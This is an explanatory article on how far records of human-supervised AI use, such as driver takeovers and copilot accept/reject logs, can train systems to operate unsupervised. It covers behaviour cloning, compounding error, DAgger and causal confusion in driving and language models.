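# Does data from human-supervised use teach an AI system to act alone?

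## What is recorded when a person supervises an AI system?

Many AI systems are first used with a person who chooses the task, watches the result and can take control. The companies that build them record this use and train later models on it, often hoping that a later model will not need such a person. Supervised-use data are records made while a person was directing, checking or able to override an AI system. Acting alone means operating with nobody checking each step or ready to take over in time. How far supervised-use data can teach a system to act alone depends on what the records contain.

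On a motorway, a driver-assistance system can steer and keep its distance from the car ahead while the driver watches. Now and then the driver takes back control by braking or turning the wheel, which is called a takeover. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers. Each 20-second clip covers the ten seconds before the assistance switched off and the ten seconds after. It combines video of the road with the car's speed and steering, the driver's use of the pedals and the state of the assistance system. The camera faces forward, so the video doesn't show where the driver was looking. Not every takeover means the driver objected to what the system was doing, because drivers also switch assistance off to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. After Wang and Zhou excluded planned manoeuvres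 and unclear cases, 6,206 clips remained.

Carmakers' own logs can contain more detail. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeover segments from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Those cars save data from the 30 seconds before and after each takeover, including the path the system planned to follow.

A copilot is a language model that proposes work for a person to accept. When a programmer uses one, a suggested edit appears on the screen, and the programmer presses a key to keep it or carries on without it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the company Cursor's tool handles over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor trains on which suggestions users accept and reject. Since April 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub has done something similar with individual subscribers to its Copilot,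 unless they opt out. Under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub may collect material including suggestions the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names, the user's movements between files, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Like the driver's reasons, the programmer's reasons for accepting or rejecting a suggestion are mostly not recorded.

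### Level 2 and Level 4

Engineers usually grade driving systems from 0 to 5 by what the driver still has to do. The scale comes from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a Level 2 system as one that continuously controls both steering and speed, within set conditions, while the driver supervises. The driver decides when to switch the system on and must notice and respond to whatever it misses.

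At Level 4 the system performs the entire driving task within set conditions. It also handles the fallback, bringing the car to a state of minimal risk if something breaks or the car is about to leave those conditions. Nobody aboard needs to watch or respond. The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy* (2026) has a new short description of Level 4, in which human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". In everyday terms, Level 2 is driver assistance (a label that the 2021 edition reserves for Level 1) and Level 4 is driverless operation.

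These levels depend on the role that the designers assign to each party, regardless of what the parties then do. A driver who stops watching still counts as the driver. So a Level 2 log comes from a car that somebody was supposed to be watching, but the level doesn't establish whether anybody was.

Similarly, people use language models either as copilots, which leave each decision to a person, or as agents, which carry out many steps by themselves.

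### How a model learns from the record

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a system observes into its next action. The car's policy turns camera images into a path, and the copilot's turns the code around the cursor into an edit.

The plainest way to get a policy from a record is behaviour cloning, which means training the policy to predict the expert's action from the expert's observations. The expert is the person or model that supplies the actions, and the learner is the model that copies them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats this as ordinary supervised learning, where "supervised" means only that each example comes with its answer. One collects demonstrations, for instance from the logs of a human operator, picks a model, and adjusts it until its predictions lie close to what the operator did. For policies that output probabilities,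 the measure of closeness in the survey *Physical AI* (2026) is the negative log-likelihood, which can be written as an average over N recorded moments:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Here oᵢ is what the expert observed at moment i, aᵢ is what the expert did, and π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability the policy gave that action. When a driver brakes, that moment adds about 0.1 to the sum if the policy gave braking a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave braking a probability of 0.1. Training lowers the average. The formula has no term for outcomes, such as a crash or a working program.

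It also matters whose actions led to the situations in the training data. Data are on-policy if the learner's own actions did, and off-policy if someone else's did. Hours of careful human driving are off-policy for a model that learns from them, and they almost always show the car near the middle of its lane, because a human kept it there. If the model later drifts towards the kerb, it meets situations that are rare in its training data. This gap between training and use is called distribution shift. One remedy is to let the learner drive and have an expert supply the right action in the situations the learner reaches, as *RoG-DAgger* (2026) does for driving models.

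Records of an assistance system at work are on-policy for the model that was running, but become off-policy for the updated model once engineers change it. Cursor's training method needs samples from the current model, so after each update the company has to release the new model to users and collect data again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours according to Jackson and colleagues. A carmaker cannot easily release a half-trained driving policy in this way.

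### Four kinds of supervised-use data

| Kind of record | Who chose the action? | Whose situations? | Whose outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by the human alone | The human | The human's | The human's |
| Accept or reject decisions | The model proposed, the human decided | Mostly the human's, plus whatever earlier accepted suggestions changed | That of accepted suggestions, often after human edits; none for rejected ones |
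| Takeovers and corrections | The system before the takeover, the human after it | The system's at first, then the human's, starting from wherever the system had got to | The human's correction; none for the plan it replaced |
| Stretches where the system acted and nobody objected | The system, with a human able to overrule it | The system's, on roads and at times that the human picked | The system's, with a human on guard |

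A finished piece of work can be a poor demonstration of how to do it. When GitHub first trained a model to suggest a programmer's next edit, it used pull requests, which are completed code changes submitted for review. The model was too cautious in its suggestions and did worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests show the final code but not the edits that produced it or their order, and they contain almost no cases where the right choice was to leave the code alone, so GitHub had to record volunteers as they edited.

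When a person accepts or rejects a suggestion, their verdict is used as a substitute for the outcome. Jackson and colleagues explain how to turn these verdicts into a reward, the number that training tries to raise. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above 25%.

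Takeovers are less clear-cut than the table suggests. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering that Wang and Zhou analysed, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, so both briefly affected the car's motion. Drivers can also take over too late, or when the system's plan was reasonable. Ren and colleagues designed their method around these two faults, because a model that simply copied such drivers would learn to react late or abandon good manoeuvres.

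Silence, when the person does not intervene, is by far the easiest of the four to collect and probably the hardest to interpret. Ren and colleagues use normal system driving as examples to imitate, along with the human driving that follows a takeover, and they give a lower value to the driving recorded in the six seconds before a takeover. This is a sensible working rule, but it assumes that a driver who did nothing had nothing to object to, when the driver may have been looking at the radio.

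### Testing on a recording and testing in motion

Engineers can score a policy in two ways, and the results often disagree. One is an open-loop test, which scores the policy's predictions on recorded data. In driving, a common score is the average distance between the path the policy predicts and the path the expert drove. Because the recording is fixed, a bad prediction doesn't change the next scene. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists low cost and reproducibility as advantages of open-loop tests, but reports that they cannot measure accumulating errors or a policy's ability to recover.

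A closed-loop test evaluates a policy whose actions change what it sees next. Real driving is closed-loop, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out, because every scene depends on what the driver did before, including any mistakes. Researchers run most closed-loop tests in simulators for safety, but simulators introduce their own inaccuracies.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests examine a policy in situations the expert encountered, while closed-loop tests examine it in situations its own actions lead to. The survey adds that open-loop scores often penalize valid alternatives. For example, a policy that waits behind a parked van scores lower if the recorded driver went round it. Open-loop scores that take safety into account seem to track closed-loop results better than scores based only on distance from the recorded path, but some policies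 still rank differently in the two tests. An open-loop test of a coding copilot checks whether its suggestion matches what the programmer typed next. A closed-loop test lets the model write the code, run it and continue from the result.

### The barometer and the storm

This section also uses some terms from the study of causes, which one weather example can illustrate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes the example from Jeffrey (1969). Whenever the air pressure in a region drops far enough, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards.

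In an invented example, the air pressure drops and the mercury in a barometer falls on 20 out of 100 days. A storm follows on 18 of those 20 days and on 2 of the other 80. Mercury and storms are then correlated, meaning that they vary together, and the probability of a storm when the mercury is low is 0.9. The air pressure is a confounder, a factor that influences two things and so makes them vary together. In many real cases, nobody has recorded the confounder.

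If someone forces the mercury down by hand on randomly chosen days, storms still come on 20 days in 100. Forcing the mercury down is a causal intervention, written do(x), which sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. So P(storm | low mercury) is 0.9, while P(storm | do(low mercury)) is 0.2.

A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened in a particular case had someone acted differently. It cannot be observed, because the case happened only once. When a barometer falls before a storm, we know the storm would have come even if someone had held the mercury up, but only because we understand the physics of barometers. When a driver brakes early, the log does not record what the system would have done next. Many counterfactual outcomes also go unrecorded when the driver does not intervene. The driving model of Ren and colleagues plans a new six-second path ten times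 a second, and the car follows only the start of each, so the log does not show what would have happened had it followed the rest.

### A record of two parties

Data from supervised use describe how a person and a machine perform together, not how the machine would perform alone. In the notation above, a driver-assistance log provides evidence about P(crash | system driving, driver watching). A company that wants a driverless car needs P(crash | system driving, do(no driver)), but Level 2 driving data never include that intervention.

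A supervised system's crash record can make it look much safer than it would be alone. Suppose a self-driving system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres, and its driver catches 99 in 100 of them. Together they crash once every 100,000 kilometres. A system that made a hundredth as many errors, with a driver who never caught any, would have the same crash record. Counting takeovers would help distinguish the two systems if we knew which takeovers had been necessary.

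People who work on road safety have long treated the driver and the automated system as a single unit. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key to safety at this level is the human supervisor's ability to step in effectively when needed. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The same applies to coding copilots. Under Cursor's simplified reward, a suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance is worth showing because a programmer will reject the other 70%. An agent that acted on every such guess would quickly damage the code with changes the programmer would have rejected.

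Records of a supervised system can be a poor guide to how it would act alone, for four reasons. Small mistakes that a person would have corrected can lead an unsupervised system into situations its training data never covered, where it makes larger ones. The system can learn to rely on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it, which is called causal confusion. The person may have acted on knowledge that was never recorded, so the system learns the action without the reason for it. And where a person stepped in, or would have, the log doesn't record what would have happened if the system had acted alone.

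## Why do small mistakes grow when nobody corrects them?

Once a driving policy trained to copy human drivers drifts away from the situations in its training data, its next action is more likely to be wrong, which takes it further away. Researchers call this compounding error. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

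### From one slip to a lost run

Take a policy that copies an expert over a run of T steps. While it stays in situations the expert would have been in, it errs with probability e at each step. Assume the worst about recovery: after the first error, every later step is wrong too. Step t is then right only if the policy got all of the first t steps right, which has probability (1 − e)^t. Adding up the chances of a wrong step gives the expected number of them:

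wrong steps = Σ [1 − (1 − e)^t], for t from 1 to T

When eT is small, each term is close to et, so the sum is close to eT²/2. This is the chance of an error somewhere in the run, about eT, multiplied by the average number of steps left after the first error, about T/2, since that error comes halfway through on average. Doubling the length of the run doubles both, so the expected number of steps affected roughly quadruples.

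Ross and Bagnell's theorem is more general and lacks the ½. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the copy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most eT², where e is now the average error rate over the expert's run. The ½ is missing because errors may come early. A policy that errs only at the first step, with probability eT, still has an average error rate of e, but it loses all T steps whenever it errs. Some tasks do punish an early error this heavily, so nobody can tighten the bound without assuming more, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

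### A person who resets the system

If a person puts the system back into a normal situation every k steps, an error can spoil only the steps left in its block of k, about k/2 on average. The expected number of wrong steps then falls to about eTk/2, which grows in proportion to T.

With e = 0.001 and a reset every five steps, the exact sums are:

| Length of run | Chance of at least one error | Wrong steps alone | Wrong steps with resets |
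|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 steps | 63% | 368 | 3.0 |

(The shortcut eTk/2 gives 0.25 for the shorter run. In a block of only five steps, an error spoils three on average, counting itself.)

A human supervisor doesn't make the policy more accurate, so the chance of at least one error is the same with or without supervision. The supervisor only limits the damage from each error, which reduces the total damage about 16-fold over 100 steps and more than 120-fold over 1,000 steps.

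This is why a good record with a supervisor is such weak evidence about long runs without one. Two policies could have the same e, but one gets back to normal by itself after five wrong steps and the other never does. With a reset every five steps, no error lasts longer than that, so both policies produce the same logs, with 0.3 wrong steps per hundred. Left alone for 1,000 steps, the first makes about 5 wrong steps and the second 368. Collecting more supervised data would give a more precise estimate of e, but distinguishing the two policies would require somebody to hold off the reset for longer than five steps.

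Real supervisors, such as drivers, react to what the system does rather than to a timer, and they sometimes react late. Their delay then takes the place of k, and the log still has no data on how the system behaves after a longer delay.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed to collect training data in the situations that the learner gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

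1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the record by behaviour cloning.
2. The learner performs the task. For every situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken there.
3. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a number of rounds, and the engineers keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

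During step 2, the expert may also take control at random times, less often with each round. Early policies make many mistakes, and without this help they spend much of their time in situations that a better policy would never reach.

DAgger's bound is linear in T because it uses the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. If the learner disagrees with the expert there at an average rate e, a run of T steps contains eT disagreements on average. That count already includes disagreements in the unfamiliar situations that earlier mistakes led to, so they don't add a second factor of T. Ross and colleagues write u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's extra cost is therefore at most about euT.

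If the expert could repair any mistake within three steps, u is about three, however long the run. If one wrong action can send the car off a cliff, u is about T and the bound is back to eT², because DAgger can't make that mistake recoverable. The e in this bound may also be larger than in the first, since the policy has to do well in a much wider range of situations.

Ross and colleagues trained a simple steering policy in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. When the policy was trained only to copy human driving, more laps of data did not help, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds.

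DAgger requires an expert to give the right action for every situation while the learner stays in control. This is easy for a planning program that can read a game's internal state, but a human driver would have to steer correctly with a wheel that the car ignores, without feeling the effect. Someone must also let the learner make mistakes. When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle, but on a public road the driver takes over. Some later variants of DAgger therefore learn from these takeovers, and others adapt the method to language model agents.

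### Does a longer task need more demonstrations?

For a long time theory seemed to show that plain cloning could need a number of demonstrations proportional to T², where DAgger needed only T on forgiving tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found the gap to be smaller than that. They studied cloning with the negative log-likelihood, or log loss. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner trains on n complete demonstrations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

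8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward that a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. T doesn't appear in the formula. If the reward depends only on whether the task gets done, R is 1 and a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with T.

The proof counts errors by whole runs instead of single steps. Until the expert and the learner first disagree, they pass through the same situations, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. This means an error measured on the expert's runs carries over to the learner's runs without growing. In each run with a disagreement, the learner loses at most R. The number of demonstrations limits how many such runs there are, because the log loss adds up the evidence from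 every step, so a long demonstration provides a lot of it.

This is all consistent with eT²/2, which was calculated with e held fixed while T grew. Under the new conditions, the chance of any error in a run, roughly eT, can stay fixed instead, so e shrinks as the demonstrations get longer. In the example above, moving from 100 to 1,000 steps would take e from 0.001 to 0.0001. The policy alone would then make about 48 wrong steps, ten times the figure for 100 steps. If e stayed at 0.001, it would make about 368, or 75 times that figure.

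This result depends on several conditions that look doubtful for a company with supervised-use data. The set of policies the system can learn must include the expert's own. If even the best available policy errs at some fixed rate in the expert's situations, an error term that grows with T can return, and more data won't remove it. The demonstrations must also be complete runs by the expert, but the log of a supervised car consists mostly of the system's own driving, interrupted by human takeovers. Finally, the expert must always act the same way in the same situation, which human drivers don't always do. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert's actions vary and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as T², and that interactive methods such as DAgger cannot avoid this in general.

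One condition is easy to meet: the policy should use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural networks do.

In the experiments, the expert was itself a neural network and the copy had the same architecture, so the copy could in principle match it. The shortfall did not grow with the length of the run for a simulated walking figure or for the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow for a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings require a more complicated policy. These experiments are fair tests of the theorem, but they are weaker evidence about copying people, who are not networks with the learner's architecture.

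Foster and colleagues also show that DAgger can still help. They construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but a mistake there is easy to repair in the second step. A learner with access to the expert can skip the hard part and learn the repair, while one with only demonstrations has to master the first step, because the demonstrations contain no mistakes and so never show the repair.

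A simpler reason why the length of a task may not matter much is that many mistakes don't last. A policy that recovers by itself within about m steps makes roughly eTm wrong steps with nobody watching, which may be acceptable if m is small. A coding model that sees an error message and fixes the line recovers in this way. But a learner can get stuck even in a task where the expert could easily recover. When Ross and colleagues trained a model to copy a program that played Super Mario Bros., Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, though one jump would have freed him. The program always jumped well before reaching the obstacle, so the model had no example of what to do when right next to it.

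### Copying a steering angle

Counting the runs in which the copy ever disagrees with the expert works when the copy can match the expert exactly, as it can with a button press or a word. But a steering angle is a real number. If the expert turns the wheel 3.2 degrees, a good copy may turn it 3.19, and by this count the two disagree at the first step of every run. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that error can grow faster than T² in this case.

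For some tasks, the error over a run provably exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre grows by 10% at every step, it reaches about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

In the proof's tasks, disturbances die out whether the expert steers or nobody does. But the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which. Each expert's reactions stabilize one system but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe, but it would fail to imitate the expert. To imitate well, a learner must commit to some way of reacting, and on at least one of the two systems those reactions amplify its own small errors. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, applying no control gave larger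 errors at first but eventually smaller ones than every policy that had learned from the expert.

The result covers smooth policies that choose one action per situation, with or without a fixed amount of random noise. Robot engineers already use methods that fall outside it. With action chunking, a policy chooses its next several actions at once and carries them out without new observations, so it reacts to its own errors less often. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it in stages into an action. In the simulations, a diffusion policy drifted less than plain cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. Even plain cloning can avoid exponential error growth if the demonstrations cover the possible situations widely enough. But if the system itself is unstable, so that disturbances grow unless someone corrects them, then on some tasks no method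 that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth.

A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), responds to the impossibility result by changing how the robot acts and how people gather the data, instead of looking for a better learning procedure.

These are worst cases. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the length of the run. Still, driving logs poorly match the condition that would rule out the danger, because better drivers produce data that spread less widely.

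### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model generates each token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed list, so the result about steering angles doesn't apply to it. But its situation at each step is the text it reads before writing more (its context), and during a long task much of that text is its own earlier output.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how mistakes build up over a long but deliberately simple task. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

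Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without error with probability p^t. At p = 0.99, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at p = 0.999, about 693. Sinha and colleagues stress that, for the same reason, a gain that looks negligible on a short test can make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

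However, p did not stay constant. It fell as the run went on, even though each turn was scored only on whether the model correctly updated its previous total, whether or not that total was right. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models were nearly perfect, so length alone was little problem for them. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were just as susceptible to this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They explain that a model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of text full of mistakes is another mistake.

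Two changes did help. Qwen3 thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, held steady at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting old turns from the context helped the models that didn't think. Asking a model to check its own work helped only partly. Thinking may have worked because of reinforcement learning, which rewards a right answer instead of a likely one, or because these models set aside their earlier reasoning and seldom looked back at their old answers. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

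Later work suggests that thinking does not fully protect a model from earlier mistakes in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem together with a failed attempt at it, and told them to check the attempt before solving the problem. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. On one set of problems, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 19%, while GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 82%. Labelling the attempt as wrong did not remove the effect. A full wrong solution to the same problem misleads a model more than an earlier sum with a small error, which may account for much of the difference from Sinha and colleagues' results. An agent that has tried and failed to fix a bug also has a full wrong solution in its context.

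*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which nobody corrects the model. Performance dropped by at least a further 14% as the number of repeated mistakes in the context rose from one to five. Models trained by reinforcement learning with errors planted in the context did 43 to 60% better in such conversations than models given the same training without the errors. This is close to the reasoning behind DAgger, that a model gets better at recovering from mistakes if its training includes the situations that follow them. Because the experimenters planted these mistakes, they only approximate the ones the model makes in use.

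The closest parallel to the person who resets the system every few steps comes from Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. A small model, Qwen3-8B, kept a ledger and had to increase a counter by one with each record. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten, once, to the count in the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. Measured by e, the model counted flawlessly, but it could not recover from an error on its own. An ordinary log of its successful runs would show its accuracy but not this inability to recover.

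Long runs without help are still possible. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic hash through 196 tool calls. Each call depends on the ones before, and a single wrong digit ruins the result. At 99% accuracy per step, the model would succeed about 14% of the time. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, which implies about 99.75% accuracy per step. Another 71 runs there gave no answer, though some were development runs that Pai and Xian had aborted.

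Success depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. This is compatible with the finding that deleting history helps, because the history contains both information the model needs for the next step and old errors. *LEAD* (2026) likewise reports that splitting a long task into isolated steps improves reliability more than just shortening the context.

When a programmer rejects a copilot's bad suggestion, they keep it out of the file and unintentionally give the model checked text to work from next. In records of accepted and rejected suggestions, the model therefore works mostly from text without its earlier mistakes. An agent that keeps its own bad edits soon works from text unlike that in the records.

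## How can a model mistake a sign of the human's decision for its cause?

A policy can predict a human driver's actions almost perfectly and still have learned the wrong reason for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two policies that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on, which is an example of causal confusion.

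### The brake light

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. When a pedestrian steps into the road and the driver brakes, the arrow runs from the pedestrian to the braking. A moment later, the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still there, and the brake light is on because of the earlier braking. No arrow runs from the light to the driver's present braking. The two occur together only because both trace back to the earlier moment, which is a confounder, like the air pressure that moves the barometer and brings the storm.

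Suppose a driver brakes ten times in an hour and the car records ten moments a second. The brake light shows what the driver's foot was doing one moment earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on will disagree with the driver only at the first moment of each stop and the first moment after it. That makes 20 errors in 36,000 moments, an accuracy of 99.94%. Engineers usually test a policy on held-out data, which are recordings not used in training. This policy would do just as well on them, because the driver also controls the brake in those recordings and the light follows.

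When the policy drives by itself, the light comes on only after the policy brakes. The light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is about 0.99. If someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would brake no more than usual, so P(brake | do(light on)) is 0.05.

More input can therefore make driving worse. With the dashboard covered, a policy can reach a low error only by detecting the pedestrian. If the dashboard light is visible, the policy can score nearly as well by relying on it, which is an easier rule to learn, and training does not favor the harder one.

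### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. Three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The fourth used a one-legged robot called Hopper, and the fifth was MountainCar, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. The demonstrations came from expert programs trained by reinforcement learning. For each task, the researchers trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but only one could see the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, that action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

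All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the extra input approached the expert's score. The policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the expert better on held-out data but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues had planted the misleading input themselves, so they also looked for a case where it arose naturally. They found one in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without the car's past path as an input.

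| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Wang and colleagues use "perplexity" for the negative log-likelihood, the same loss that behaviour cloning lowers. If the logarithms are natural, the two values mean that the policy with history gave the expert's action a typical probability of about 43%, compared with 37% for the policy without it. An intervention means that the game's own AI took over because the car had been stuck for 30 seconds. The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove only about half as far before an intervention.

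De Haan and colleagues seem a little too confident when they call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic driving. The evidence is a single comparison, the ranges for interventions and collisions overlap, and the table doesn't show what in the history misled the policy. But the comparison does show how badly a held-out score can rank two policies.

### Searching for the right inputs

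If a policy relies on the wrong inputs, engineers can try to identify the right ones. De Haan and colleagues treat each input as either a cause of the expert's action or not, so n inputs give 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. MountainCar with the previous action added has three inputs and therefore 8 possible graphs, while 30 inputs give over a billion.

Training a separate policy for each graph would take far too long, so they train one network to stand in for all of them. At each training step, they draw a random list G of zeros and ones, one for each input, and blank out the inputs marked zero. The network also receives the list, so that it can tell a blanked input from one whose value happens to be zero:

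π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of inputs and ⊙ means multiplying item by item. After training, choosing a G gives a policy that uses only the inputs G selects.

The demonstrations cannot settle which G is right, since a policy that uses the brake light fits them about as well as one that uses the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues tried a standard statistical test on the MountainCar demonstrations, which asks whether an input says anything about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. Hardly any input did. The two real causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits of extra information, and the planted one carried 0.027. In MountainCar the previous state and action fully determine the car's present position and speed, so even a real cause adds nothing new. Something from outside the recordings has to decide, and they propose two ways of getting it:

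- **Trial runs.** The policy performs the task with one choice of G, and the engineers note its total reward. After each run, a linear regression estimates how much each input raises the reward, and later runs favour the inputs that seem to help.
- **Expert queries.** The engineers run a mixture of the policies, pick out the situations where different choices of G lead to the most different actions, and ask the expert what to do there. The best G is the one whose policy agrees with the expert.

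After tens of trial episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, the method scored close to a policy without the planted input and identified the true causes. For the Atari games, another network first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. The method then removed the damage in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro.

The graph search with expert queries can be compared directly with DAgger, which also queries an expert about situations the learner reaches. With the same small number of queries, the graph search earned more reward than DAgger on MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. This makes sense because DAgger has to learn the right action in each new kind of situation, while the graph search only has to choose among policies it already has. However, the queries closed only part of the gap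 to a policy without the planted input, and they did not work on the Atari games.

The search also depends on each input representing a separate thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar inputs so that each number combined all of them, the results got worse. Trial runs on a public road would probably be too dangerous, because at the start of the search each input has an even chance of being blanked out, including one that shows a pedestrian.

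### Cars that stay stopped and robots that repeat themselves

The two best-studied forms of causal confusion both come from what a policy knows about the recent past. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes one of them, the inertia problem. The policy in that study drove in a simulated town using a camera image and the car's current speed. In the training data, a car that is standing still almost always stays still the next moment, for instance because it is waiting at a red light. The policy learned to associate zero speed with no throttle, so it often stopped and then failed to start again.

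More data of the same kind made this worse. Codevilla and colleagues trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and with more data, a larger share of runs failed because the car stayed still. In most conditions, training on 10 hours gave the best results. They suggest that as the dataset grew, common behaviour increased faster than variety.

As a remedy, they trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose an action. This encourages it to use visual evidence of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road or the state of a traffic light, and rely less on the speed reading. Some cars still stayed stopped, but in a new town with new weather, the share of successful runs rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

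Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied policies that repeat the expert's previous action in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. A driver who waits at a red light and then pulls away repeats the previous action at every moment except when the car starts to move. A policy that sees two successive frames can infer the previous action and copy it, which is correct except at the crucial moment when it should pull away.

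The researchers tested whether policies do this by training some to copy experts on six simulated robots, with the joint positions from the last two moments as input. A separate network then tried to predict each next action from the nine before it. Its error was between 3 and about 40 times smaller for the copies than for the experts, so the copies were much more repetitive. Some copies of the running robot's expert never started to move.

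Policies given two frames did better than those given one on five of the six robots, since a single frame shows where the joints are but not how fast they are moving. Wen and colleagues therefore kept the history and tried to remove only the harmful part. They trained an extra network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to prevent this. Because the previous action is also useful evidence about the next one, they gave the adversary the next action too. The policy then loses only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. A further penalty discourages the policy from keeping any information it doesn't need.

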